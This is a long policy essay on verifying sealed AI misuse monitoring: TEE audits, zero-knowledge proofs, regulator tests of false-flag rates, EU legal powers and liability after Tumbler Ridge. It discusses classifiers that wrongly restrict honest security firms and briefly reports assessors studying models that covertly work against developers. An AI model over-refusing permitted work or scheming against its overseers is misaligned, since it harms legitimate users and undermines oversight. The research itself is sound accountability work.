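Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers use Apple's own chips, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple promised to publish the software images within 90 days. In October 2024, it released source code for some security components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac.

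Apple's approach makes inspection easier than most, but other companies can't adopt it. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Apple's system and Google's Private AI Compute for their proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems. It also contends that design flaws in both could undermine the privacy they promise. The paper proposes an open alternative that runs on ordinary commercial chips, so it has an interest in the comparison. Google also sells confidential computing to business customers, but according to *Beyond Training*, Google's documentation in May 2026 did not list this option for the service that runs Gemini.

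Outsiders know more about the faults in Meta's system because Meta commissioned two audits and let the auditors publish them. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent February 2025 on the first, with full access to the source code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, confirmed that the system handles user data only inside TEEs and that the app refuses to connect to a TEE that shows signs of tampering. They found no indication that Meta could read or keep the data. They also reported 28 issues. The table sorts them by severity and by what Meta did about them:

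| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* reports that Meta had fixed all eight high-severity problems before launch, but the audit lists two as only partially resolved. The auditors published Meta's reasons for leaving the eight less severe issues unresolved.

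Several findings concerned the public evidence, which matters as much to a restricted user as the encryption does. Three faults would have stopped researchers from compiling a full list of the software that handled people's messages. Meta fixed all three, but Hess and colleagues still recommended automated public tools to collect and archive everything in the log, and a fixed limit on the delay between logging a version and releasing it.

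NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days on the second audit. The audit covered attestation, the log proofs and the instructions given to Output Guard, a safety model (NCC Group, 2025). NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no messages, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the company that relays their requests. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings in this audit. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* describes the system's privacy protections as strong but with critical dependencies.

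Both audits are good evidence that Meta built what it described, and that careful engineers still made serious mistakes that outsiders had to find. They are weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, because the auditors examined a message-summarising service in 2025, a year before Incognito Chat appeared, and Meta has since revised the design. When Trail of Bits did its review, for instance, the software did not check the attestation of its graphics processors, but the latest white paper describes a TEE that shuts down if this check fails.

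Trail of Bits also didn't comprehensively analyse the open-source software that supports Output Guard. Its audit set out to answer questions about privacy, security and transparency, not how often a safety classifier refuses harmless requests. An AI provider could therefore pass an equally thorough audit and still wrongly flag most of the penetration testers it serves.

WhatsApp also lets users export a report on their use of Private Processing. It includes the chip's attestation, AMD's certificates, Cloudflare's signature and the hashes of shared files such as the integrity models. This is close to the record a restricted customer would need. However, the reports are off by default, so someone who turns them on only after a block may be too late. The white paper lists summaries and writing suggestions as the types of request in the report, so it is unclear whether the nurse could get one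 for Incognito Chat.

### Trust in the chip and its owner

All of this evidence depends on the chip being secure. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Both companies replied that they had not designed these products to resist such attacks.

A customer who fears an outside hacker can be fairly reassured, since few hackers can get physical access to a data centre. A customer who wants to hold the provider accountable has less reassurance, because the provider may own the server. Trail of Bits advised Meta to document the custody of every chip, use tamper-evident protection for its machines and eventually let third parties verify these measures. Meta now logs the identities of its authorised machines, so a chip compromised elsewhere should not be able to join the system unnoticed. When a provider rents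 its servers from a cloud company, its own employees cannot easily reach the hardware.

The customer also has to trust the chip's maker. Meta puts collusion with its hardware suppliers outside the scope of its defences. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds the operators of third-party networks and the abuse-monitoring systems themselves to what users must trust. This is still a much shorter list than everyone at the provider with the right password. In a dispute over one firm's account, it seems very unlikely that a provider would attack its own hardware to forge an alert, because writing a bad rule and logging it accurately would be easier.

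### Proving a decision without trusting a chip

A company can use cryptography to show that it followed its rule even if nobody trusts its computers. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues considered decisions such as which taxpayers to audit, where publishing the rule would help people evade it. They argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They aimed for procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker fixes its rule in advance and applies it to everyone.

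The decision-maker first publishes a commitment to the rule. It then gives each affected person a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces the decision from her data. A court can later order the decision-maker to open the commitment and can judge whether the rule is lawful.

Suppose the provider's rule gives one point for a question about a software flaw, two for a question about keeping a connection open and three for a question about avoiding detection, and restricts an account at six points. The security firm's three requests score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. On 1 October, the provider committed to the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. It now proves that it knows four numbers that match the commitment and bring the firm's records up to the threshold. The firm can verify this without learning the numbers. The provider could not have produced the proof if the threshold had been seven on 1 October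 and it had lowered it to six after seeing the firm's score.

Such a proof would have answered part of the Houston teachers' complaint. SAS could have shown, without revealing its formula, that it used the same one for every teacher. The proof would not have helped a teacher whose students' test scores were wrong, because applying the formula correctly to wrong scores still gives a wrong result. For the same reason, the security firm's proof would need to refer to the commitments to its session records. Otherwise, the provider could base the proof on sessions that never took place.

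A real classifier performs billions of calculations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Checking these is much cheaper than repeating them. Suppose the prover gives C as the product of two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

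A(Br) = Cr

which takes three million. If C is wrong, a random r drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly expose it. Zero-knowledge systems for AI models use random checks in this spirit, but on committed numbers, so that the verifier never sees the tables.

Sealed monitoring complicates the method, because whoever makes the proof has to process both the rule and the data. A tax authority can do this because it already has the taxpayer's return. Here the provider's staff may not read the sessions and the firm may not see the weights, so the proof would probably have to come from software inside a TEE. The firm would then no longer need to trust the chip to produce a correct result, but would still need to trust it to keep the sessions secret. If the firm has already sent in its records for an appeal, the provider can make the proof on ordinary computers.

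### What users could verify about a hidden list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) addresses a similar problem in systems such as Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan. Critics feared that Apple, or a government pressuring it, could add lawful pictures to the secret list of abuse images, and users would have had no way to find out.

The paper sets out three cryptographic remedies. Outside groups can certify that they approved the list, and users can check the certificates without seeing the list. The company can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it. Users eventually receive notice if the system has wrongly matched one of their pictures. The researchers considered these protocols practical but acknowledged that technology alone could not fully resolve concerns about the list or how a company runs the system.

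Their third remedy helps the customer who is never told, a problem that attestation does not solve. The second remedy could also be adapted for security firms. A trade association might write 100 typical sessions from authorised penetration tests, and the provider would prove that its committed classifier flags none of them, or reveal how many it does flag. This would be harder than proving that an image is missing from a list, because the provider would have to prove a full run of the classifier for each session. The provider could train its classifier to pass those 100 sessions and no others, so the association would need to keep writing new ones.

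### The cost of a proof

The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly but is still long. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Qu and colleagues reported in *zkGPT* (2025) that they could prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than an earlier general-purpose system.

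At those speeds, a provider could not prove every safety check it makes. Separate 15-minute proofs for each of the security firm's 120 requests would take 30 hours on one machine. With a classifier the size of GPT-2, proving all 120 would take 50 minutes. Proving only the three flagged requests would be much quicker, but it would not show how the software linked them. Since most safety checks lead to no dispute, the provider could keep the commitments for all of them and make proofs only for customers who appeal.

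Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, while AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so engineers have to convert the classifier. The converted version can give slightly different scores. If the firm scored 0.901 against a threshold of 0.90, a small difference could reverse the result. The provider would therefore have to use the converted version for its real decisions. Otherwise, the proof would be about a program that did not make them.

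A less demanding option is to let an independent reviewer rerun the committed classifier on the firm's records, which takes seconds. The firm has to trust her, and she has to trust whoever supplies the weights unless the weights' hash matches the one in the alert. For a block that lasts a few hours, even this review is probably excessive, and an alert signed inside a TEE should be enough. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the effort mainly when the restriction is permanent, the two sides still disagree about which rule the software applied, and the provider will not show the classifier to anyone else.

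## How a regulator can measure errors without reading conversations

A proof can show the security firm which rule the provider applied to its account, but not how many other honest customers that rule has cut off. No single customer can find this out, but a regulator could by collecting results from many accounts. The regulator has four realistic methods, and only one requires anyone to read real conversations.

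| Method | What the regulator needs | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test accounts | Accounts it controls and scripts of honest work | How often honest work leads to an alert, a restriction and a failed appeal | The provider may recognise the accounts |
| Test set in a TEE | The provider's classifier and cases with known answers | How often the classifier flags harmless and harmful cases | It stops at the alert |
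| Noisy totals | The provider's counts of alerts, restrictions and appeals | Which groups lose their accounts or win appeals unusually often | It cannot separate right alerts from wrong ones |
| Opened random sample | A list of real flags and the records behind some of them | The share of real flags that are right | Customers may refuse |

### Planted test accounts

The regulator asks working penetration testers to turn ordinary jobs into scripts, each with several days of questions. It runs the scripts through accounts that look like any other customer's and includes the client's authorisation letter in half of the scripts. It then records every alert, warning and restriction, and appeals each restriction.

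Planting accounts is the only method that lets a regulator follow a decision through to the appeal. Suppose 12 of 300 planted accounts receive alerts, nine lose access and three get it back on appeal. The regulator then knows that appeals corrected a third of the wrongful restrictions. It can also compare the scripts with and without a letter to learn whether the letter affects what the software does.

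Test accounts on sealed services are hard to open, because OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it has approved. The regulator would probably have to borrow accounts from real businesses. It should also vary the scripts and timing, because the software checks for coordination across accounts. If three hundred accounts ran similar scripts in the same fortnight, the similarity alone might trigger alerts, and the regulator would then overestimate the false-flag rate.

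### How many harmless cases are enough

If the software wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, the chance that n independent harmless cases produce no flag at all is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the false-flag rate were 1% or more, a regulator that ran 299 harmless cases would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no flags. A regulator that sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

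| False-flag rate to rule out | Harmless cases needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the audit produces one flag rather than none, the regulator needs 473 cases instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%.

For a provider with a million accounts, ruling out an error rate of 1% would offer little reassurance, because a rate just under that could still affect almost 10,000 innocent customers. The regulator would want at least the 2,995 cases. When the software links requests over several days, each case has to be a whole account history. At 120 requests each, like the security firm's nine days, 2,995 cases would require about 359,000 requests. Rewording one job 2,995 times would take less work, but the cases would not be independent, and the regulator would learn little about other jobs.

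The average false-flag rate can also be low even when the software wrongly flags many members of a small group. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a security firm, and the software flags 60% of honest security firms but no other honest customers. The overall false-flag rate is then only 0.06%. A random sample of 2,995 honest customers would include about three security firms and would produce no flags about one time in six. The provider could then truthfully announce a rate below 0.1% while the software was flagging most honest security firms.

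The regulator should therefore test security firms separately, which takes far fewer cases if the problem is large. If 60 of 100 varied penetration-testing jobs trigger a flag, the true rate for such jobs is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to show that the alert is nearly useless as evidence against a security firm.

### A test set inside a TEE

The provider wants to keep its classifier secret, and the regulator needs to keep its test cases secret. *Attestable Audits*, by computer scientists at Cambridge, addresses this kind of standoff for AI models in general:

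1. The TEE starts, creates a key pair, and attests to its software and its public key.
2. The provider encrypts its model for that TEE. The auditor does the same with its test program and test cases, which it has agreed with the regulator.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that prevents code from either side from tampering with the result.
4. One overall result leaves the TEE. The TEE signs it together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the cases, and publishes it in a log.

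When someone later uses the model, another trusted execution environment (TEE) can attest that the answer came from the model with that test result. If the same design were applied to safety monitoring, the security firm could use the classifier's hash in its alert to look up the classifier's published false-flag rate. The design also lets a user take a signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

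The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, to fit into the available memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed one on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

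| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor. At the prices in the table, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The 21.7 times given in the paper's summary is for the ordinary processor without a TEE. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs with their own TEEs.

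A regulator could afford this measurement even at the prototype's prices. If each request and its answer total 500 tokens, 2,995 cases of 120 requests would use about 180 million tokens and cost roughly $10,400. The work would take one machine about three years, or 100 machines 11 days. A classifier that mostly reads text and writes very little should be faster.

The compression is a more serious problem. The paper's design can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two models behave alike. They differed by 7.5 percentage points in general knowledge. A classifier that changed that much could flag different customers, so the regulator should insist on testing the version that makes the real decisions.

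In more recent work at OpenAI, Tetali similarly argues that confidential computing and attestation can offer "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone". These guarantees cover who can access data and how software processes it, but not how often the software flags honest work.

### Why a test set cannot show how many real flags are right

Suppose the regulator runs 3,000 harmless and 100 harmful cases through a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones and detects 95% of the harmful ones. The classifier flags about 98 cases, and 97% of those flags are correct. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 misusers, only 9% of the flags were correct, even though the classifier had the same error rates.

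The regulator made one test case in 31 harmful, but only one real account in 10,000 belonged to a misuser. A larger test set still wouldn't show how common misuse is among real customers. If a provider advertises "97% of flags correct" after such a test, that figure depends as much on the regulator's choice of cases as on the provider's software.

### Noisy totals

If the provider sorts its alerts, restrictions, appeals and reversals by the customer's line of business, the regulator can compare groups. With invented figures:

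| Group | Customers | Restricted | Appealed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 50,000 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Security firms | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 60 |

Here the provider restricts security firms 200 times as often as accountants, and security firms win 75% of their appeals, compared with 30% for accountants. These differences are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the software is unfair to security firms. Criminals may pose as security firms more often than as accountants, and security firms may keep better records for an appeal.

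Publishing exact totals can also expose a customer. If a table shows one restricted security firm in Malta, anyone who knows that only one security firm there uses the service can identify it. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total before publication. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much any one customer can affect the outcome, so no published result may be more than e^ε times as likely with that customer in the data as without it.

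With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.105, so including the Maltese firm makes any given result at most 10.5% more likely. If each customer can add no more than one to a total, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is 10 here. About 95% of the time, the noise then changes the total by no more than 30. The 200 restricted security firms might appear as 188 or 221, and the contrast with accountants would still be visible.

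Adding random noise to published figures works badly for rare categories. If the provider restricted two veterinary laboratories for suspected biological misuse, the published figure might be 25 or −9, and it would be negative about 40% of the time. Readers could not tell two restrictions from none or from 20. The provider could combine figures for several years or types of laboratory, but this might hide the group that its software misjudges. It would be better to give the regulator the exact figures in confidence and add noise only to the public version.

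Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Twelve monthly tables with ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1.2 for a customer who appears in all of them, which raises the limit from 1.105 to about 3.3. The tables should count customers instead of alerts, because a firm with 30 alerts would require 30 times as much noise.

### Opening a random sample of real flags

Someone has to examine a sample of real flags to find out how many are right. The provider first commits to a numbered list of all the accounts flagged over a period such as the past six months. The regulator draws numbers at random only after the provider has committed to the list, so the provider cannot drop embarrassing cases. The regulator then obtains the records from the customers and checks them against the commitments made when the software processed them. A reader marks each flag as right, wrong or impossible to judge.

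An independent reviewer could read the conversations and report only its results to the regulator. For a bank, the bank's own security team could even read them instead, if the independent reviewer rechecks some of the team's judgments.

In the example of a million accounts, the software flagged 1,095. If the reader examines 100 of them and finds nine misusers, the best estimate is that 9% of the flags are right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%. If the other 91% are wrong, the software has flagged about 1,000 innocent accounts out of a million, a false-flag rate of 0.1%. The regulator gets this rate from real customers, without inventing test cases. It learns almost nothing about missed misusers, because the sample includes only flagged accounts.

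Relying on customers' consent to open their records can badly distort the measured error rate. OpenAI says its customers can share records to "support an investigation into verified abuse", but a guilty customer has good reason to refuse. Suppose the regulator asks 200 flagged customers, of whom 17 are misusers and 183 are innocent. If 60% of the innocent customers agree but only 10% of the misusers do, the opened records will cover about 110 innocent customers and two misusers. Fewer than 2% of the flags in those records will appear correct, although the true share among all 200 customers is about 9%. The bias can also go the other way if honest lawyers and penetration testers refuse because they owe their clients confidentiality.

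An honest report would say how much the refusals could change the result. In this example, if all 88 customers who refused were innocent, 1% of the 200 flags would be right, and if all of them were guilty, 45% would be. That range is too wide to be of much use. If a legal order cut the refusals to 10, the range would be only five percentage points wide, before allowing for sampling error.

The order would usually have to go to the customer, who might delete incriminating records before complying. The commitments would at least show that records were missing, and the regulator could count that case as unresolved instead of quietly replacing it with another.

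### What the Digital Services Act can reach

A regulator can compel a provider to take part only if a law covers the system. The DSA has the most detailed inspection powers, but they are poorly suited to sealed business services. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that carries extra duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

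The duties that come with ChatGPT's designation under the DSA include independent audits and access to data, but the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, though they see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. A similar case could be made for a classifier that closes consumer accounts, since a user who loses the account loses everything that depends on it.

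If the DSA does cover the classifier, the Commission can require a designated service to provide the data needed to assess its compliance, under a rule reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* includes a paragraph that also requires the service to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. The DSA's preamble mentions data on the accuracy of content moderation systems, which would include a false-flag rate if the provider had measured one. Approved researchers can also request data, but only to study systemic risks and what the service does about them, so they would have to argue that wrongful restrictions are common enough to threaten users' fundamental rights.

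The Commission can also inspect a designated company's premises and copy its records. Officials and the experts they bring may question key staff there and require explanations of algorithms and data handling, as Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* sets out. These powers would help the Commission uncover a hidden threshold, but not read sessions encrypted under a customer-managed key.

The Commission did not designate the API, which the security firm uses. National regulators have weaker powers that cover online intermediaries in general, which may include the API. According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*, these powers include demanding information from other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. A regulator could try to use this power to get session records from the security firm. It would first need to suspect the provider of breaking the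 DSA, so the power suits an investigation better than a routine random sample.

### Data protection authorities and the AI Act

Data protection authorities are better placed than DSA regulators to audit a sealed business service. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out audits, demand any information they need for their work, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. They need not show that the service is large or that it publishes anything. They can investigate a misuse classifier whenever it processes personal data, as it does when it links a named tester's questions over nine days. An authority could therefore demand the provider's totals and the information needed to test the classifier.

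The authority could also ask the customer for records, because a business that puts personal data into an AI service is usually responsible for that data under the GDPR. A customer-managed key doesn't prevent this if the authority can order whoever controls the key to produce the records. But EU countries may limit access to data covered by professional secrecy, so law firms and hospitals might be exempt from a sample. The authority could examine whether the testers' data are accurate, but it could not restore the firm's account just because the firm suffered a loss.

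The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. It can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. API access is close to what a regulator needs to run planted accounts, but the provider would know whose accounts they were unless the Commission arranged otherwise.

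A provider may rely on a misuse classifier to reduce the risks of its general-purpose model. The Commission could then reasonably ask how well the classifier works, even though the classifier is not the model. It would mainly want to know whether the classifier misses attacks. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but a few hundred wrongly restricted security firms probably fall well short of the large-scale harm it requires. The Commission's evaluation power is also directed at the model, not at conversations in a customer's storage.

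| Power | Does it reach a misuse classifier? | Does it reach content under customer-managed keys? | Methods it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, designated services | Arguably for consumer ChatGPT, probably not for the API | Encrypted copies only | Test set, totals |
| DSA, national regulators | Only if the service is an online intermediary | Possibly, through the customer | Totals, opened sample in an investigation |
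| GDPR | Yes, if it processes personal data | Through the customer, subject to secrecy rules | Test set, totals, opened sample |
| AI Act | Indirectly, as a safeguard for a model | No | Test set, planted accounts |

A regulator could also try ordering OpenAI to open a sample of its Private Retention logs, which would settle whether the company can decrypt them.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors examine

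Outside experts can also audit a provider by agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their initial focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which does not include wrongful restrictions of customers.

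Four organisations are studying danger from AI models themselves. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire analyses the inside of models, and Transluce reviews OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

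Under OpenAI's wider plans for outside assessment, assessors would check whether safeguards against misuse by customers withstand jailbreaks and keep models from giving people dangerous cyber or biological capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Those tests are important, but they don't measure how often harmless customers are flagged. A classifier that flagged every security firm would do very well in them, so somebody also has to run harmless cases and count how many are flagged.

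The terms of the pilots also matter because OpenAI could use similar terms for an audit of restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the assessors get much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

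Under sealed monitoring, an assessor with full employee access could run a test set through the classifier and compare the provider's totals. The assessor would still need the customers' help to open a sample of conversations.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with some terms worth copying. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on further access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar clause could prevent an assessor from publishing the false-flag rate it measured for a safety classifier, because such classifiers are never released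 to the public.

Customers could avoid that restriction by auditing the alerts themselves. If 40 banks checked every alert they received and pooled the results, they might find that 276 of 300 alerts were false, without showing any conversations to each other or the provider. This would give a good estimate of the false-alert rate for large banks that take part, provided their security teams judged their own colleagues honestly. The estimate would be much less informative for a firm with three penetration testers, and such firms would need their trade association to organise a separate count.

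## Who answers for a wrongful restriction or a missed danger

Even if a trade association showed that most alerts about penetration testers were false, the security firm would still have lost its AI tools partway through its job for the hospital group. If the hospital group cancels the contract, the firm will want somebody to pay for the loss. Five parties played a part, and each can truthfully name something it could not have known.

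### What each party could have known

| Party | What it controls | What it could not have known | What it could have found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The rule, the threshold and the restriction | What the testers typed | How often its software flags honest security firms, and what this firm had to say |
| Security firm | The session records and the hospital group's letter | The threshold, and which questions the software would link | Whether its testers stayed within the letter |
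| Cloud host | Machines and storage, and on some platforms the monitoring | Whether the firm had permission to attack the systems | Whether its machines ran the approved software |
| Chip maker | The TEE and the keys that vouch for it | What anybody runs on the chip | Whether the chip has flaws |
| Individual tester | His own questions | That his questions and his colleagues' would together look like an attack | Whether the letter covers the server he asked about |

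The chip maker has the simplest defence. Its chip authenticated the program that produced the alert, so the maker would be at fault only if a flaw in the chip let somebody forge the alert. A cloud company that merely rents out machines is in a similar position. But on Amazon's platform, Amazon runs the monitoring for Anthropic's models, so Amazon could blame the classifier and Anthropic could blame the way Amazon ran it. A customer there should insist on a contract that names one company to handle complaints about both the classifier and how it is run.

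The security firm should keep its logs, reply to a specific notice and make sure its testers stay within the terms of the letter. It would be unfair to blame it for crossing a threshold that the provider keeps secret. A bank that suspends an analyst because of a Safety Case has little excuse for not knowing what the conversations said, because it made the decision itself and could have read them first.

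The provider didn't know what the testers had typed, but it set the threshold, decided that an alert was reason enough to cut off a customer, and could have asked the firm for an explanation. Nobody else could have prevented the mistake so easily. This is a good reason to hold the provider responsible by default, and to excuse it if the firm ignored a notice that named the sessions.

### "No knowledge, no liability"

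A provider might hope that sealing its service protects it from lawsuits as well as protecting its customers' secrets. Christakis and Swire, two scholars of privacy law, set out the reasoning in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, under the heading "No knowledge, no liability". Their example is Meta's Incognito Chat. The argument has four steps:

1. Lawsuits over harm connected with chatbots depend largely on what the company knew or should have known.
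2. A company that cannot read a conversation does not know what was in it.
3. It also has no internal record that a plaintiff could later use to prove that it knew.
4. Sealing therefore removes much of the company's liability.

The argument implies that careful companies are worse off, because the more rigorously a company looks for signs of imminent harm, the more evidence it creates for anyone who later sues it for not acting. Christakis and Swire call this a perverse incentive, but they don't recommend sealing the evidence as protection against lawsuits. They also point out that a plaintiff could still argue that the company *should* have known about the danger.

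The claim that liability depends on knowledge fits missed dangers much better than wrongful restrictions. When a user hurts somebody, the victim has to explain why the provider should pay for another person's act, usually by showing what the provider knew. But when a provider cuts off the security firm, the firm is complaining about the provider's own act. If the contract allows restrictions only for actual violations, the provider cannot defend itself by saying it did not know whether there was one. If the contract allows restrictions on suspicion, the provider will probably win because of that wording, whether or not the evidence is sealed.

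The claim that a sealed provider knows nothing is more accurate for Meta than for OpenAI. In Meta's Incognito Chat, the classifiers' results never leave the TEE, while OpenAI's system sends the company a category and a severity. Suppose OpenAI receives the alert "violence, high", does nothing, and the user then attacks somebody. The victim's lawyer would argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, and OpenAI would reply that most such alerts are false. A court could blame a provider in this position for doing nothing, even though the provider knew too little to judge whether it should act. The provider's safest legal course is to restrict everyone the software flags, so fear of liability for missed dangers could increase the number of wrongful restrictions.

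### Choosing not to know

The obvious reply is that a company that builds a service whose contents it cannot read has chosen ignorance, and that a court can judge this choice. American law has a doctrine of wilful blindness for people who avoid learning an inconvenient fact. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

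Sealed monitoring by itself does not fit these conditions well. A provider with a million accounts knows that some customers misuse the service, but that does not mean it believes any particular customer does. It can also say that it sealed the records because banks and law firms needed confidentiality, and that its software still looks for misuse. The doctrine would fit better if the provider had received an alert about the security firm and then refused to open the sessions and the letter that the firm offered.

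Negligence is a more promising basis, since it doesn't require proof that the provider knew anything about the firm's conduct. A court could ask whether a reasonable company would have set that threshold, whether it had tested the software on penetration testers, and whether anyone was available to hear an appeal. It could answer all of this from the provider's own files, without reading any conversations. Christakis and Swire reach a similar conclusion about Incognito Chat, arguing that accountability has to move to the design phase, when the company chooses the criteria for its classifiers and refusals.

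Liability for design still requires proof that the bad design caused the harm. The security firm can probably prove this, because it has its own records and an expert could rerun them through the software with a different threshold. The victim of a missed attack would have to show that a reasonable threshold would have caught the attacker, but the attacker has the records needed to show this, or in Incognito Chat, nobody does. Moving liability to the design phase therefore helps restricted customers more than it helps victims.

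### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern the opposite mistake, in which the company identified a dangerous user but did not report her. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and a brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using the service.

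OpenAI had banned the user after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not reporting the account.

Victims and their families began suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California in April. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges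 that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases on two grounds. In September, it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argues that a chatbot developer has no legal duty to warn anyone, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI made this second argument in a filing weeks before 7 December, when a version with most redactions removed became public (*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). The reports of 7 and 8 December mention no ruling on either ground.

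On 3 December, the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's conversations secret. She ordered the parties to publish the complaints, which quote from the conversations, on 8 December, with narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete chat logs, according to Bot Mutiny.

In a related argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, because its employees had discussed calling the police eight months before that attack.

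The ruling on the duty to warn will affect how much legal protection a provider gains by sealing its service. If the court finds no duty to warn, even when staff have identified a dangerous user, a company doesn't need ignorance as a defence to this kind of claim. If the court finds a duty, knowing about users becomes much more expensive, which gives companies a stronger financial reason to stop reading what users write.

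### What a sealed system would have changed

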